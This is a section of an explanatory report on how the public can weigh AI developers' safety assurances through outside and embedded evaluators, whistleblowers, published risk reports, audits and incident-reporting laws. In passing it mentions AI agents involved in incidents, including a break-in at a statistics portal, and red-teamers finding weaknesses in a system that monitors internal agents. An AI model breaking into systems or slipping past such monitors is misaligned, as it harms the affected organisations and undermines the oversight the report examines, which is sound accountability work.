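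These examples show that neither company's assurances are always false. They don't show how often the assurances are false, because the public never hears about inadequate safeguards that a developer missed or kept to itself. Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but that number depends on how hard it searched as well as how often its agents misbehaved. A developer that has disclosed nothing may not have searched, and a citizen who punished every disclosure would discourage developers from searching.

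### Outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator may find problems that the developer missed, and has less reason to keep quiet about them. Suppose an evaluator vouches for 90% of adequate safeguards. She detects and reports 70% of inadequate ones, and vouches for the other 30%. If a model's safeguards were as likely to be adequate as not, her assurance raises the probability that they are adequate from 50% to 75%. If she knowingly vouches for half of the inadequate safeguards she detects, because she wants to work with the company again, she vouches for 65% of inadequate safeguards in total, and her assurance raises the probability to only 58%.

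Evaluators do find problems. METR and Redwood Research employees spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found several new weaknesses. But evaluators often have little time, as SecureBio found with Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

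Outside evaluators depend on developers for information. When METR evaluated GPT-5, its confidence in the results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This was sensible, since only OpenAI knew some of the answers, but it made METR's verdict less independent of OpenAI's.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to their models. It has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The prospect of a job at an AI company can also be an incentive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* notes that AI companies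 have paid reviewers for testing and hired away their staff with better offers. It recommends that the companies fund a separate nonprofit, which would then pay the evaluators.

An outside evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. METR used to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval, but the companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the report. If a developer can block a report, citizens may never learn that an evaluation took place, so they cannot treat the lack of a report as a warning.

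### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the people who built it. Better access should raise d. If it let the evaluator in the example find 90% of inadequate safeguards instead of 70%, and she still reported all those she found, she would do as well as the inspector.

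Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter that set minimum conditions for independence, under which an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture does not meet the first condition, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. An Accenture evaluator might be candid, but a citizen cannot tell whether she would have kept quiet to protect her firm's other contracts.

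In October Anthropic made a better arrangement with METR, giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up the right to block their publications. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which conducts narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

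METR's report of 5 November, which came from a separate agreement, shows that reviewers with internal access can discover things that outsiders with only the public documents could not. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

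Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Citizens therefore have to trust METR for its estimate, though they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

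### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before any outsider could. If three employees know about a problem and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. A manager who expects this also has less to gain from hiding the problem. But if the employees all fear for their jobs, they may all stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing their shares. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

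A California law passed in 2025 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team may have less protection. Stronger protection makes employees more likely to disclose problems they know about, and could have helped the engineers at Morton Thiokol. It doesn't help a company detect problems, so it could not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers while nobody at the company knew about it.

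### Published safety cases

When a developer publishes its reasoning as well as its conclusion, outsiders can look for mistakes without special access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the argument relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was so small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

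METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated research in a major field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. So a developer can be right about a risk even when its published argument should not convince anyone. A citizen who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the more useful finding that the company might well have offered the same survey as evidence if the risk had been higher.

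Publishing a risk report is most useful when competent people have time to read it. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web notes that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance can demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

### Voluntary audits, legal audits and reporting rules

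On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. Vellante (2026) observes in *The AI control gap* that the accord does not create a public authority with guaranteed access or the power to penalise a company that ignores it.

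A good auditor could still find problems, but a signatory can choose an auditor that asks easy questions and then tell the public it has passed an audit. If careful and careless companies can both say this, audits produce more assurances but don't help the public tell which companies are careful.

Illinois has an audit law, which takes away a developer's option of having no audit, the option a careless company would be most likely to choose. Whether the law does more than that depends on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and how much the public can read. A bipartisan proposal in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI backed it in September. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside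 testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that the law should also make companies fix the deficiencies testers find. If a company had to delay a release whenever it failed an audit, the release would once again be evidence about its safeguards.

Reporting rules limit how long developers can wait to admit a problem after discovering it. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days to admit the Medicare problem. However, California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and would probably not have included a break-in at a statistics portal.

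Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the government may introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI has told parliament it would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting deadline alone would not have solved the government's problem in September, because OpenAI had sent its notice of a break-in to an inbox for tips from the public. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email arrived.
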